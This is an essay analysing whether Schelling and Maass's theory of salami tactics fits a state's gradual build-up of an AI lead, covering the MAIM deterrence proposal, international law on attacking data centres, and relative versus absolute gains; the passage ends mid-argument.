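# Salami tactics and the AI lead: where the comparison with territorial encroachment fails

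## What are salami tactics, and why do they work on land?

Salami tactics gain ground on a rival in steps so small that no single one seems to the rival worth fighting over. A state moves a fence, or builds a fort on a disputed island, then waits and does something similar again. Each step is a fait accompli, meaning that one side changes the status quo without the other's consent, and the other must accept the change or risk a fight to undo it. Together, the steps can add up to a gain that the rival would have fought to prevent if it had come all at once.

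The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Hungarian politics in the 1940s. During the Cold War, deterrence scholars adopted it to describe how states encroach on territory and spheres of influence little by little. Some writers on artificial intelligence now use it for a country that builds an advantage in AI in steps too small to make a rival act. Whether that newer use is sound depends on why the tactic works. Land is the best case for studying this because the theory is most developed there and there are records of who held what.

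### From Budapest to Schelling

Mátyás Rákosi led the Hungarian Communist Party after the Second World War. His party won 17 per cent of the vote in November 1945, against 56 per cent for the Smallholders' Party, and within three years it ran the country. Rákosi (1952) explained the method in *How we took over Hungary*, a speech to party trainees that February. The party gauged likely reactions before making demands, and it started with modest ones so that its opponents would not join forces. It first asked for government control of the banks, and only later for nationalisation of the largest ones. In industry it began with the mines and moved on to machine factories and foundries, in four or five phases over several years.

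In the English translation, Rákosi uses "Salami Tactics" only for the pressure that made the Smallholders expel their own members group by group. TIME, which brought the speech to English readers that April, applied the phrase to the whole method of "demanding a little more each day". The magazine also noted an exception, which was that Rákosi wanted control of the entire secret police from the first day. He admitted, too, that the presence of Soviet troops had ruled out armed revolt. An army therefore backed the gradual demands, which is easy to forget when people use the phrase for gradualism in general.

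There is some doubt about how deliberate the tactics were. The image is older than the speech, since Popik's *Salami Tactics* reproduces a dictionary citation from June 1947 in which people in Budapest were already remarking that Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami. But the historian Mark Mazower thinks that commentators imposed the pattern on eastern Europe in hindsight. His *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?* (1998) describes a process that was more muddled and opportunistic than the metaphor implies.

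The economist Thomas Schelling established the idea in deterrence theory. His 1966 book *Arms and Influence* illustrates it with a child whose parent tells him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in, so he is not yet "in" the water. If nobody objects, he stands up, which gets no more of him wet. Then he wades without going deeper, and then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he moves back and forth. Before long the parent is shouting at him not to swim out of sight. Good Authority's *'Salami tactics' in the East China Sea* (2013) reprints the passage.

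The parent had a rule and could enforce it, but between dry land and deep water, the next few inches never looked different enough from the last few to justify a scene. Schelling's condition for the tactic is that there be "no sharp qualitative division between a minor transgression and a major affront". Where trespass comes in continuous degrees, an intruder can start below the level that provokes a reaction and gradually go further.

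The parent's problem is worse between states, because enforcement may mean war. "Many territories are just not worth a war", Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment*, and the hard part of deterrence is persuading an adversary that one would fight for them anyway. Salami tactics undermine that persuasion. Van Jackson, a security scholar and former Pentagon strategist, classes them as the gradual form of the fait accompli. In *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (2016), he borrows Schelling's observation that each probe makes the defender's commitment look "porous and infirm" without quite triggering it. One remedy Schelling proposed was to build a reputation for punishing small trespasses occasionally, at random. Good Authority calls that risky, which seems right, since the punisher has to start a fight over something that everyone agrees is trivial.

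### Maass's definition

People used the term "salami tactics" loosely for decades before the political scientist Richard Maass set out to define it precisely and build a model around it. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) defines them as repeated, limited faits accomplis that gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. Maass breaks this definition into four features.

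One condition is rivalry. The two states have long competed in the same arena, and each sees the other's moves as part of a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That makes minor acts important. Friendly neighbours can leave it to surveyors when a border fence moves fifty metres, but between rivals the same move may be the start of a larger encroachment.

Salami tactics also rely on the fait accompli, which Dan Altman, a political scientist who has collected the main data on the subject, explains with a robbery. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) describes an armed criminal who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot him and take it, which is brute force. He can demand it at gunpoint, which is coercion. Or he can grab it and bet that the owner won't attack him to get it back. This last move is the fait accompli, and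 it leaves the owner, rather than the criminal, having to start the violence.

The remaining two features are limited scope and potential repetition. Each step must be small enough that the victim would lose more by reversing it than by accepting it, and there must be some prospect of another. Maass defines salami tactics as a policy, so a campaign that the victim stops after one step still qualifies. He does not require a master plan either, since an opportunist can decide on later steps after early ones succeed. His definition therefore holds up fairly well against doubts like Mazower's.

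### When does a rival let a slice go?

Maass's model has two moves. The state decides whether to launch a fait accompli. If it does, the rival decides whether to accept the result or retaliate, by war or by something milder such as sanctions. The notation is short:

- *i* is the influence that the slice moves from the rival to the state.
- *xR* is what the rival expects to lose later if it lets this slice go, and *xS* is what the state expects to gain later.
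- *v* is the probability that retaliation reverses the slice.
- *r* is what retaliating costs the rival.
- *c* is what the fait accompli costs the state, and *u* is the punishment that retaliation inflicts on it.

Let the status quo be worth *Q* to the rival. If it accepts, it is left with *Q* − *i* − *xR*. If it retaliates, it pays *r* and still suffers the losses whenever retaliation fails, which leaves it with *Q* − *r* − (1 − *v*)(*i* + *xR*) on average. It should accept when the first amount is larger than the second, and the comparison reduces to

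*r* > *v*(*i* + *xR*).

In words, the rival accepts a slice when retaliation costs more than the present and future influence it can expect to save by retaliating.

Suppose, for illustration, that a slice is worth 2 and the rival fears losing another 3 later. Retaliation would have an even chance of preventing both losses, but the rival would lose 10 by retaliating. Retaliation would save it 0.5 × (2 + 3) = 2.5 on average, which is less than 10, so it accepts. If the state instead took twenty such slices at once, with no later losses to fear, retaliation would save 0.5 × 40 = 20 on average, and the rival would fight.

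| Illustrative case | Loss now (*i*) | Feared later loss (*xR*) | Expected saving, *v*(*i* + *xR*) | Cost of retaliating (*r*) | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slice | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 10 | Accepts |
| Twenty slices at once | 40 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Fights |
| One slice, nineteen more foreseen | 2 | 38 | 20 | 10 | Fights |

As the last row shows, a rival that is certain the first slice begins a series of twenty should fight over that slice, for the same reason it would fight over all twenty together. With these numbers, it should fight if it expects to lose more than 18, the value of nine slices, later on. The tactic therefore works only if the rival doesn't see the series coming, doesn't believe in it, or cares much less about later losses than about a war today. Maass stresses short time horizons and the rival's uncertainty about the state's plans. If the rival keeps expecting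 to lose only 3 later on, it can face the same small choice twenty times and lose 40 in all, because what it has already given up doesn't count in the next decision.

On the state's side, a slice that the rival will accept is worth taking when *i* + *xS* > *c*. Putting the two inequalities together gives *r* > *v*(*c* + *xR* − *xS*), from which Maass reads off the five conditions that make salami tactics attractive:

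- Retaliation is costly for the rival (high *r*). The state can help this along by fortifying what it has taken and by talking up the danger of escalation.
- Reversal is unlikely (low *v*), which is a reason to change things on the ground quickly and thoroughly.
- The fait accompli is cheap (low *c*), for instance because local sympathisers do most of the work.
- The rival has little fear of further predation (low *xR*). Hence the legal pretexts, the promises that this is the last demand, and the claims that some officer exceeded his orders.
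- The state expects further gains (high *xS*).

The combined inequality sets a lower and an upper limit on the size of a slice. A slice must be large enough to be worth taking and small enough for the rival to let it pass, and the five conditions widen the range between those limits. In the example the upper limit is 17, so the state could safely take eight slices at once but not nine.

In Maass's second scenario, the state expects punishment and goes ahead anyway. This happens when (1 − *v*)(*i* + *xS*) > *c* + *u*, that is, when the gain is valuable enough, and hard enough to reverse, to be worth the punishment. Sanctions that hurt the state without reversing its gain are an example of such punishment.

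Maass simplifies by representing the whole future with the single terms *xR* and *xS*, and leaves out any change that a slice makes to the two sides' strength in the next round. Formal models of shifting power address that problem.

### How common is it?

Since 1918, states have gained territory by fait accompli far more often than by threat. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (Altman, 2017) counts 112 "land grabs" that seized territory between 1918 and 2016, where a land grab is an attempt to take a small part of another state rather than conquer all of it. Over the same years, only thirteen publicly declared threats led to a cession, a ratio of between eight and nine to one, which Maass rounds to nine. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his new book *Taking Territory*, the data now cover 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024, and the main form of conquest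 has become seizing a small area and then trying to avoid war.

These counts show that states usually gain land by taking it rather than by demanding it, but they are weaker evidence about slicing, because a land grab can be a single episode that nobody expects another to follow. The comparison also leaves out private threats and territory that a government gave up out of fear, without an explicit threat. The book attributes many grabs to national image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers, which fits poorly with a state that calmly weighs *i* and *xS*. The method is also dangerous, because miscalculated faits accomplis have set off many of the wars since 1945.

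*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two states or a stretch of ambiguous border. A red line is a threshold past which a state says or implies that it will act, and it is weakest where nobody is sure which side a place lies on. Islands are the clearest example. Of the 36 island seizures Altman counts since 1918, only the one in the Falklands led to war.

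### Florida, 1810 to 1819

Maass's two case studies are the American acquisition of Florida and Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. The Florida case shows how the steps fit together. The United States wanted Florida, which Spain held, partly because the rivers that carried Southern exports reached the sea through Spanish territory.

In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to tell the people of West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they broke with Spain. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison annexed the district. Another agent, George Mathews, gathered seventy Georgians and nine Floridians who called themselves "Patriots", and in March 1812 they took the town of Fernandina and Amelia Island on the Atlantic coast. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed Mathews but told the governor of Georgia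 not to make the Patriots return what they had taken. American forces took Mobile without a fight in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson marched into Florida with more than a thousand men to fight the Seminoles and seized every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. President James Monroe said that Jackson had exceeded his orders. The next year Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida to the United States.

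This case meets each of Maass's conditions. Spain was in no position to retaliate because it had just come through a civil war, rebels were breaking up its American empire, and in October 1818 the European powers agreed not to give it military aid. John Quincy Adams, Monroe's Secretary of State, made retaliation riskier still by threatening to recognise the rebel republics. Spain could not reverse its losses once local rebellions had dissolved its authority, and Washington needed only a few agents, some frontier militia and one short campaign. Madison and Monroe limited Spanish fears by blaming renegades and pleading self-defence.

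They also offered Spain a fixed border further west. Spanish leaders came to see a clear boundary with Mexico as the best result they could still get from the negotiations. In the model's terms, they had given up on *i* and were trying to reduce *xR*. Adams agreed to the boundary and renounced the US claim to Texas. Six years later, as president, he told his envoy to Mexico to sound out its leaders about moving the border west.

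Maass picked Florida because it fits his model closely, so the case illustrates the logic without testing it. He leaves cases in which states chose not to slice to later work. It is also hard to say how much of the result came from slicing. The faits accomplis began the process, but Spain finally ceded Florida in negotiations under threat, with Adams warning its envoy that Spain might soon have no Florida left to give. Spain was also so weak by 1818 that an open invasion might have succeeded too.

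### What the logic takes for granted

Territory supplies several things so reliably that a theorist of land hardly has to mention them.

Salami tactics take something the rival already holds. The rival's payoff starts from a status quo, *Q*, and each slice subtracts from it. Spain had governors and garrisons in Florida, and the man in the street had his wallet in his hand. If the rival never had the thing, there is nothing to subtract and no earlier state for retaliation to restore, so it is unclear what probability *v* would represent.

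Both sides can also see who holds what. Slicers exploit uncertainty about when the defender will fight, but possession itself has to be plain, because the rival is responding to a gain it knows has happened. It may be unclear who owns an island, but everyone can still see whose flag went up there last week. A gain that the rival never notices is a successful secret, which works by a different mechanism.

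The rival then loses the same *i* that the state gains. Maass lists this zero-sum view of influence among his key assumptions, and he notes that if the two sides value a slice differently, the rival may not react as the state expects. The assumption is reasonable for land, at least as a first approximation, because two states cannot both control the same fort.

Finally, a slice in the model lasts unless retaliation undoes it. The model has no term for a gain that erodes by itself while the state takes the next one. Twenty slices of 2 add up to 40 only if the state still holds the first when it takes the twentieth. That condition holds for land, since districts like Baton Rouge do not return to their former owners by themselves.

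### From territory to an AI lead

An AI lead is the margin by which one country's AI capability exceeds a rival's. People measure it by how many months the rival is behind, by test scores, or by compute, which is the computing power used to train and run AI systems and consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres. Such a lead could grow in small steps, as with Schelling's child. The leading country, the builder, would add a data centre, train a somewhat better model and automate a little more of its research. Its rival would decide that no single step was worth a crisis. After some years, the margin would be large enough to matter in a war or to determine what each side could demand in peace.

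The comparison comes from a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about a route to it that they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out research without people and design their own successors. They give the example of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, ten years of progress would fit into one.

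A state that got there first might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, a degree of power that leaves its rivals' fate subject to its will. A state that tried and lost control of the system would endanger everybody. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. They name this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The threat runs up a ladder:

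- spying on the rival's AI developers
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the finished model disappoints
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because an AI project is much easier to sabotage than to protect. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions, and saboteurs could still get in through the staff or the network. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to spell out the steps of escalation, put data centres far from cities, and open their projects to inspection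 so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services.

The threat of sabotage applies only to "destabilizing" projects, so it needs a line between those and ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the open-ended problems that have no purely technical fix. If AI capability rises by degrees, a builder may be able to advance in small steps, as the child did at the water's edge. The AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney has argued that a state could salami-slice its way to superintelligence.

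## Does building AI at home cross a rival's line?

In Schelling's example of salami tactics, a child gets into trouble because his parent had told him to stay out of the water. A country that adds a data centre inside its own borders usually hasn't broken any such rule. Its rival may have good reason to fear the result, but it had no claim to the land, the building or the chips, so the comparison with salami tactics mostly fails here. The comparison works better where states have agreed to limit what they do at home, and where a country's AI depends on things outside its borders.

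Maass's Florida case shows the difference between taking a rival's territory and building power at home. When Madison annexed the district around Baton Rouge, Spain lost a fort and its authority over the people who lived nearby. If he had put the same effort into building frigates in American yards, that would also have weakened Spain relative to the United States, and perhaps left it no better able to hold Florida, but it would not have removed any Spanish governor from his post.

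The concept of a fait accompli is useful only where the rival had some right to be asked first. Read literally, the definition covers both territorial encroachment and building AI at home, since the United States doesn't ask China for permission to build a data centre. But it would then cover nearly everything a state does, including raising taxes and training engineers. Maass's examples in *Salami Tactics* are wider patrols, new fortifications and occupied territory, and his model starts from a status quo that both sides understand.

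### The legal position

International lawyers draw much the same distinction. The leading statement comes from a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States in 1984 over the mining of its ports, attacks on its oil installations and American support for the contra rebels. The United States withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985, so the judges ruled on the merits without hearing its side. Congress had meanwhile accused Nicaragua of, among other things, militarisation that Washington considered excessive and proof of aggressive intent.

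The International Court of Justice (1986, para. 269) refused to assess the United States' complaint that Nicaragua was excessively armed. It held that no rules of international law limit a sovereign state's armaments, except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to all states. If a state may build as many tanks as it likes, it may presumably build data centres, most of which serve ordinary customers. The Court also treated a state's choice of economic system as its own affair, which seems to cover subsidies for AI.

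A rival that wants to stop the building by force is in a much worse legal position. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, who teach law in the United States, list three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024): the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises force, or a state defends itself against an armed attack that is under way or imminent. They concluded that China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to count as such an attack on the United States. In most cases they did not think it was even a prohibited intervention, which is the lesser wrong of coercing a state over matters that are its own to decide.

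They did find that corrupting the data Chinese developers train on would probably not amount to force, and that a carefully designed operation might break no rule at all, though they say they are not advocating this. So some of the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder may be lawful, depending on the details, while missile strikes on data centres are not.

Even if the law is out of date and lawyers ought to write rules for peacetime preparation, a builder can't have crossed a line that they have not yet drawn. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, calls the law's time limits "myopic" because the rules on force cover how wars start and how armies fight them but neglect what states do to prepare in peacetime. AI is one of his examples, but his complaint is mainly about the choices that developers build into military systems long before anyone uses them, rather than about how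 much a state builds.

### A line on one's own soil

States can draw such a line by agreement, as Germany's neighbours did after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within fifty kilometres east of it, and Article 44 treated any breach as a hostile act against the signatories. Germany had little choice about signing, but in 1925 it voluntarily confirmed the arrangement at Locarno, with Britain and Italy as guarantors.

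On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland. They were German soldiers on German soil, and the British politician Lord Lothian is usually credited with remarking that they were only going into "their own back garden". But France lost a buffer that had protected its border and left western Germany open to a French advance if Germany attacked France's allies in the east.

The Rhineland therefore fits Maass's account even though no border moved. Both sides had accepted a status quo, France had a stake in it, and Germany changed it without asking. Hitler also tried to calm fears of a next step, as states using salami tactics do. The day his troops entered the Rhineland, he offered France and Belgium a 25-year non-aggression pact and said Germany was willing to return to the League of Nations, but two years later he annexed Austria.

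The agreement gave France a legal case but did not make the decision to fight much easier. French generals overestimated the German force and wanted to mobilise before acting, but ministers were unwilling to order mobilisation with an election due that spring. Few people in Britain wanted a war over German troops entering part of Germany. The Council of the League found that Germany had broken its treaties, but no country forced it to withdraw.

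No treaty between the United States and China limits how much compute either may build or how capable its models may be. Nothing between them therefore matches Article 44 of the Treaty of Versailles, which defined German remilitarisation of the Rhineland as a hostile act. If they signed such a treaty, building a data centre in Texas could violate it, and either country might exceed the limits in stages, as Iran did with its limits on uranium enrichment from 2019.

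Some proposals would enforce a line against states that never accepted it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, cites a 2023 article by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that members should be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter" even in a country outside the agreement. By the reasoning of the International Court of Justice, that country would have broken no rule. The Security Council could authorise force against it, but not against the United States or China, the two states that matter most, because both have vetoes.

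Breaking a promise does not automatically give other states the right to attack. In the Nicaragua case, the judges found that a state may bind itself on domestic matters such as holding free elections, but that breaking such a commitment could not justify force. An arms treaty might be different, particularly one with enforcement terms like Locarno's. The safest reading is that breaking an agreement at least gives the rival grounds for complaint, and that what the rival may do next depends on the terms.

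### Who has to start the fight?

Salami tactics work largely by shifting the burden of escalation, so that the victim has to start the fight. Maass quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing: "The former defender is now the potential challenger." To shift that burden, the aggressor has to move quickly and keep the step small, and its soldiers risk being shot at when they cross the line.

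A state using salami tactics is trying to reach a position where its rival would have to be the one to attack. A state that builds AI at home is in that position from the first day, without crossing a line or going through a dangerous moment.

Attacking a data centre would also be harder to justify than retaking lost land. If Spain had sent troops back to Baton Rouge, they would have been fighting for a place Spain had governed, and the fighting could have ended once they held the fort again. A rival that strikes a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia attacks the homeland of a nuclear power, in a place the rival never governed, and recovers nothing. In Maass's terms, the cost of retaliating (*r*) is very high, and the chance of reversing the slice (*v*) can only mean the chance of slowing the builder down.

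This kind of strike is a preventive attack, made out of fear of what a rival may become. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, defines the term in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) as using armed force, or related means such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict, as opposed to using the tools of normal peaceful competition. The possible targets he lists include laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power plants, AI models and the people who work on them.

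Researchers disagree about how practical it would be to attack a rival's AI projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to an earlier version of his criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They stand by the MAIM paper's claim that frontier AI is easy to sabotage, and add that security at most AI companies is poor.

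Both may be right, because they consider different kinds of sabotage. To ruin one large training run, a saboteur might need to reach only a few buildings or employees. To undo a lead that a country has built over years, the saboteur would have to damage much of an industry and keep damaging it as the country made repairs. The threat of sabotage therefore works better against a sudden bid for superintelligence than against a lead that grows gradually.

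Since the burden is already on the rival, a state building AI at home has little need to keep its steps small or hide where they lead. China, for example, announced a strategy to become the leading AI power by 2030. Such an announcement would be a mistake for a state using salami tactics, because a rival that can see the whole series coming should fight over the first slice. But a plan to develop AI at home is ordinary industrial policy, and publishing it gives nobody a new right to attack. A builder may still have reason to conceal projects that a rival has singled out as intolerable.

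### Is a bid for superintelligence an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that "pursuing ASI [artificial superintelligence] dominance can be considered an act of war". They argue that a state with sole access to ASI could quickly invent weapons that give it overwhelming superiority, perhaps including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on promises of peaceful use, so in their view rivals should treat the project as an imminent threat to their existence. Allies would also have cause for alarm, since the builder might lose control of the system.

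Hendrycks and Khoja were replying to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on MAIM. They quote it as calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They argue instead that the bid for dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that the threat of sabotage is self-defence that preserves a balance of power.

The RAND description is accurate but does not settle much, because every deterrent threat is coercive, including a threat to retake an island. The difference lies in the demand. The owner of an island wants others to leave it alone, whereas a state that practises MAIM wants a rival to stop doing something at home that no rule forbids. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat of force as well as its use, so the law supports RAND's position on the upper rungs of the ladder. On the lower rungs, where a saboteur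 might spoil some training data, Corn and Jensen's Lieber Institute article suggests that the answer is less clear.

The claim about an act of war has more serious problems. Under the Charter, the test is whether an armed attack has occurred or is imminent, and Hendrycks and Khoja's own timetable makes it hard to argue that one is imminent. Some critics worry that an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. But a state with months to act also has time to negotiate or go to the Security Council.

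Some lawyers judge imminence by the last chance to prevent an attack rather than by the hours left before it, and a rival's last chance to stop a superintelligence might come well before anyone used it. Even on this view, there generally has to be evidence that the other side has decided to attack, and a decision to build a system is not in itself a decision to use it against somebody.

The argument also depends on whether superintelligence would let one state dominate a nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts this in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, is unlikely to give any state high confidence that a first strike would disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent. Such an opponent has submarines, mobile launchers and decoys, and in the worst case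 could program its missiles to need no further contact after launch. If the attacker perfected missile defence, the opponent could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or place them near its ports in advance. On this account, an AI leader would have limited leverage over a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival would have less reason for extreme measures.

Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that they mean far more capable AI than Fearon does, and nobody can test either claim on a system that does not exist. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do, which makes Fearon's view less reassuring. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack.

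Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that a bid for superintelligence could cause a war, but a poor case that it would be an act of war, because a state can frighten its rival into attacking without doing anything to it. The project they most want to deter is recursive, "fully autonomous" research, which they distinguish from the AI-assisted research that companies do today. Even by their standard, a country that keeps adding data centres, training better models and automating some of its research would not have committed an act of war.

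Rivals have a stronger case when they object to the risk of losing control of an AI, because that harm would cross borders. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. It found Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had killed more than forty British sailors, but it also found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by later sweeping the mines itself. Likewise, a neighbour of a reckless AI project might have a good legal complaint but no right to act against the project on its own.

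### How governments have judged such attacks

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that building superintelligence "is not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation". They expect norms to change once national security officials understand the danger. They compare the policy they have in mind to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The nuclear record is the best evidence of how governments respond when one state attacks what another is building at home.

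On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel argued that Iraq was working towards a weapon that would threaten Israel's survival, and that the strike had to happen before the reactor started up because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This is much like the argument for MAIM. Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, affirmed Iraq's sovereign right to develop technology and nuclear power, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

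Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspection, so there was an agreed line, and the Council did not treat Iraq as having crossed it. AI has no such treaty, which makes the case for striking a data centre weaker still. In the years after the raid, Iraq pursued a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium.

However, condemnation did Israel little harm, because the Council imposed no sanctions. Governments have since become more tolerant of such strikes. Few protested when Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and the Council did not condemn the United States for bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, though an American veto would have blocked any condemnation. This somewhat supports the prediction that norms will shift.

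But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had also found Iran in breach of its obligations earlier in the month of the American bombing. It reached the same finding on Syria only in 2011, nearly four years after the Israeli raid. China was harder to attack even before it had the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964. Both leading AI powers now have nuclear arsenals, so governments' tolerance of the raid on Syria is weak evidence of how they would react to a strike on a data centre in either country.

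The RAND critics would rather have norms that protect the country building AI. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, which would create an agreed line in the builder's favor. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) emphasizes making the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would not seem worthwhile.

### How much of an AI lead is at home?

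The argument so far assumes that a country builds its AI on its own territory, but no country does so entirely. American companies design the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML and memory largely from South Korea. TSMC has opened a plant in Arizona, but production is still centred in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory.

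Buying those chips takes no territory from China. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, and TSMC sells to its customers willingly. American export controls are different, because they cut off chips that Chinese firms had been buying. But the dependence does change the burden of escalation. China could cut off American AI's hardware by blockading Taiwan, without touching American soil, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China would still be risking a war with the United States, and Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry in such a war anyway.

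Data centres abroad raise a similar problem. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it and operate it with American firms. OpenAI and its partners planned to use one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirati government invited the American firms, so their presence is not encroachment, and a strike on the campus would be as unlawful as a strike on a data centre in Virginia. It would probably be less dangerous for the attacker, because the Emirates have no nuclear weapons and American leaders might not treat an attack on Abu Dhabi as an attack on their own country. A builder that moves compute overseas therefore gives up some of the protection that makes building at home so safe.

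Many researchers at American AI companies grew up in China and took their first degrees there. When they leave, China loses expertise that the United States gains, so their move is more like a transfer between the two countries than buying a chip is. But the researchers choose to move, and a government that wants to keep them can try to stop them at its own border, without attacking anyone.

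## Does one country's gain in AI come out of another's share?

Maass's assumption that the rival loses whatever the state gains is roughly true of land. For AI it is often false, because a country can get richer by using software that its rival wrote. But some parts of an AI lead come at the rival's expense, including those that matter most in a war.

### Shares and amounts

A contest is zero-sum when one side's gains equal the other's losses. A positive-sum interaction increases the combined total, so both sides can gain, though one may gain much more. A country makes an absolute gain when it has more than before, and a relative gain when its position improves compared with another country's.

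Suppose countries A and B each hold 50 of 100 districts, and A seizes five of B's. Suppose instead that each country has an income of 100, and AI raises A's income to 132 and B's to 108.

| Case | B before | B after | Change in amount | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Districts | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | −5 | 50% to 45% |
| Income with AI | 100 of 200 | 108 of 240 | +8 | 50% to 45% |

B's share falls by five points in both cases. But in the first, B loses five districts along with their people and taxes, while in the second it can buy everything it bought before and have 8 left over. It is less clear whether B is safer, since A now has 24 more than B that it could spend on weapons.

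In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist S. V. Miller argues that anything states might fight over can be divided, and that dividing it is always zero-sum. He calls any good that comes of an agreement afterwards a "dividend". He gives the example of the 1993 agreement in which India and China reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. India settled for less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. On this view, B's extra 8 is a dividend, and B's government should ask whether A's larger economy will help A get more of whatever the two countries are dividing.

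### When a smaller share hurts

In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about whether governments do, or should, care more about their own country's gains or about its gains relative to others. One side was optimistic about cooperation. Ernst Haas, writing about western Europe in the 1960s, thought its governments were arguing "no longer over the slice of the pie to go to each" but increasingly over how to make the pie bigger.

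Joseph Grieco replied for the realists, who hold that states have to look after their own security because there is no government above them. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he argued that the optimists had misunderstood how the lack of such a government affects states. The realist Kenneth Waltz, quoted in an Open University course, made a similar point when he wrote that even large gains for both sides won't bring cooperation "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

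Grieco expressed the worry as a formula, *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is a state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much the state minds the gap. For B, *V* is 8 and *W* is 32, so *U* = 8 − 24*k*. If *k* is more than one third, B counts itself worse off even though it is richer. Grieco expected *k* to be higher toward adversaries than toward allies, and higher in security than in trade.

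The formula doesn't explain why a state should care about the gap. Powell (1991) argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that states care because of the constraints they face, not because of their preferences. In his model, states care only about their own long-run gains, but a relative loss can still hurt them if the other side can turn its advantage into force. Where a state would lose more by fighting than it could gain, the same states cooperate and ignore the gap.

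Suppose countries A and B may go to war, and the winner would take the whole income of both. Economists who study conflict often write B's chance of winning as *b*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ), where *a* and *b* are the two countries' resources and *m* measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. Without AI, each country has an income of 100, so B has an even chance of winning 200 and can expect 100 from a war, the same as in peace. With AI, A's income is 132 and B's is 108, and what B can expect from a war depends on *m*.

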